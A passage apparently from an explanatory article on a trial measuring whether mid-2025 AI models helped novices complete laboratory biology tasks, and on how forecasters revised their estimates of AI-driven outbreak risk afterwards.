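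The participants were not very impressed by the AI models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and people who used them asked for materials sooner but did not ask for the right ones more often. Refusals are unlikely to explain the result, because the companies' safety classifiers were switched off.

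The trial also casts doubt on one result that Epoch AI counted against the 2025 forecasters. Those who doubted that AI would help non-experts were marked wrong because OpenAI raised its risk rating, which is the company's own judgement of its models. In the trial, mid-2025 models gave novices at most modest help. The trial and the rating are not directly comparable, because the rating also covers risks other than biology, and Epoch AI thinks that a later model, GPT-5.2, met OpenAI's standard. But forecasters who had in mind what novices could do in a laboratory had a better case than the survey's marking suggests.

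Three months after their first answers, 65 of the 77 forecasters took part again, this time knowing the results. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Parry and colleagues wonder whether these forecasts will prove too low, as so many benchmark forecasts have. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%, from 0.3% in the first survey.
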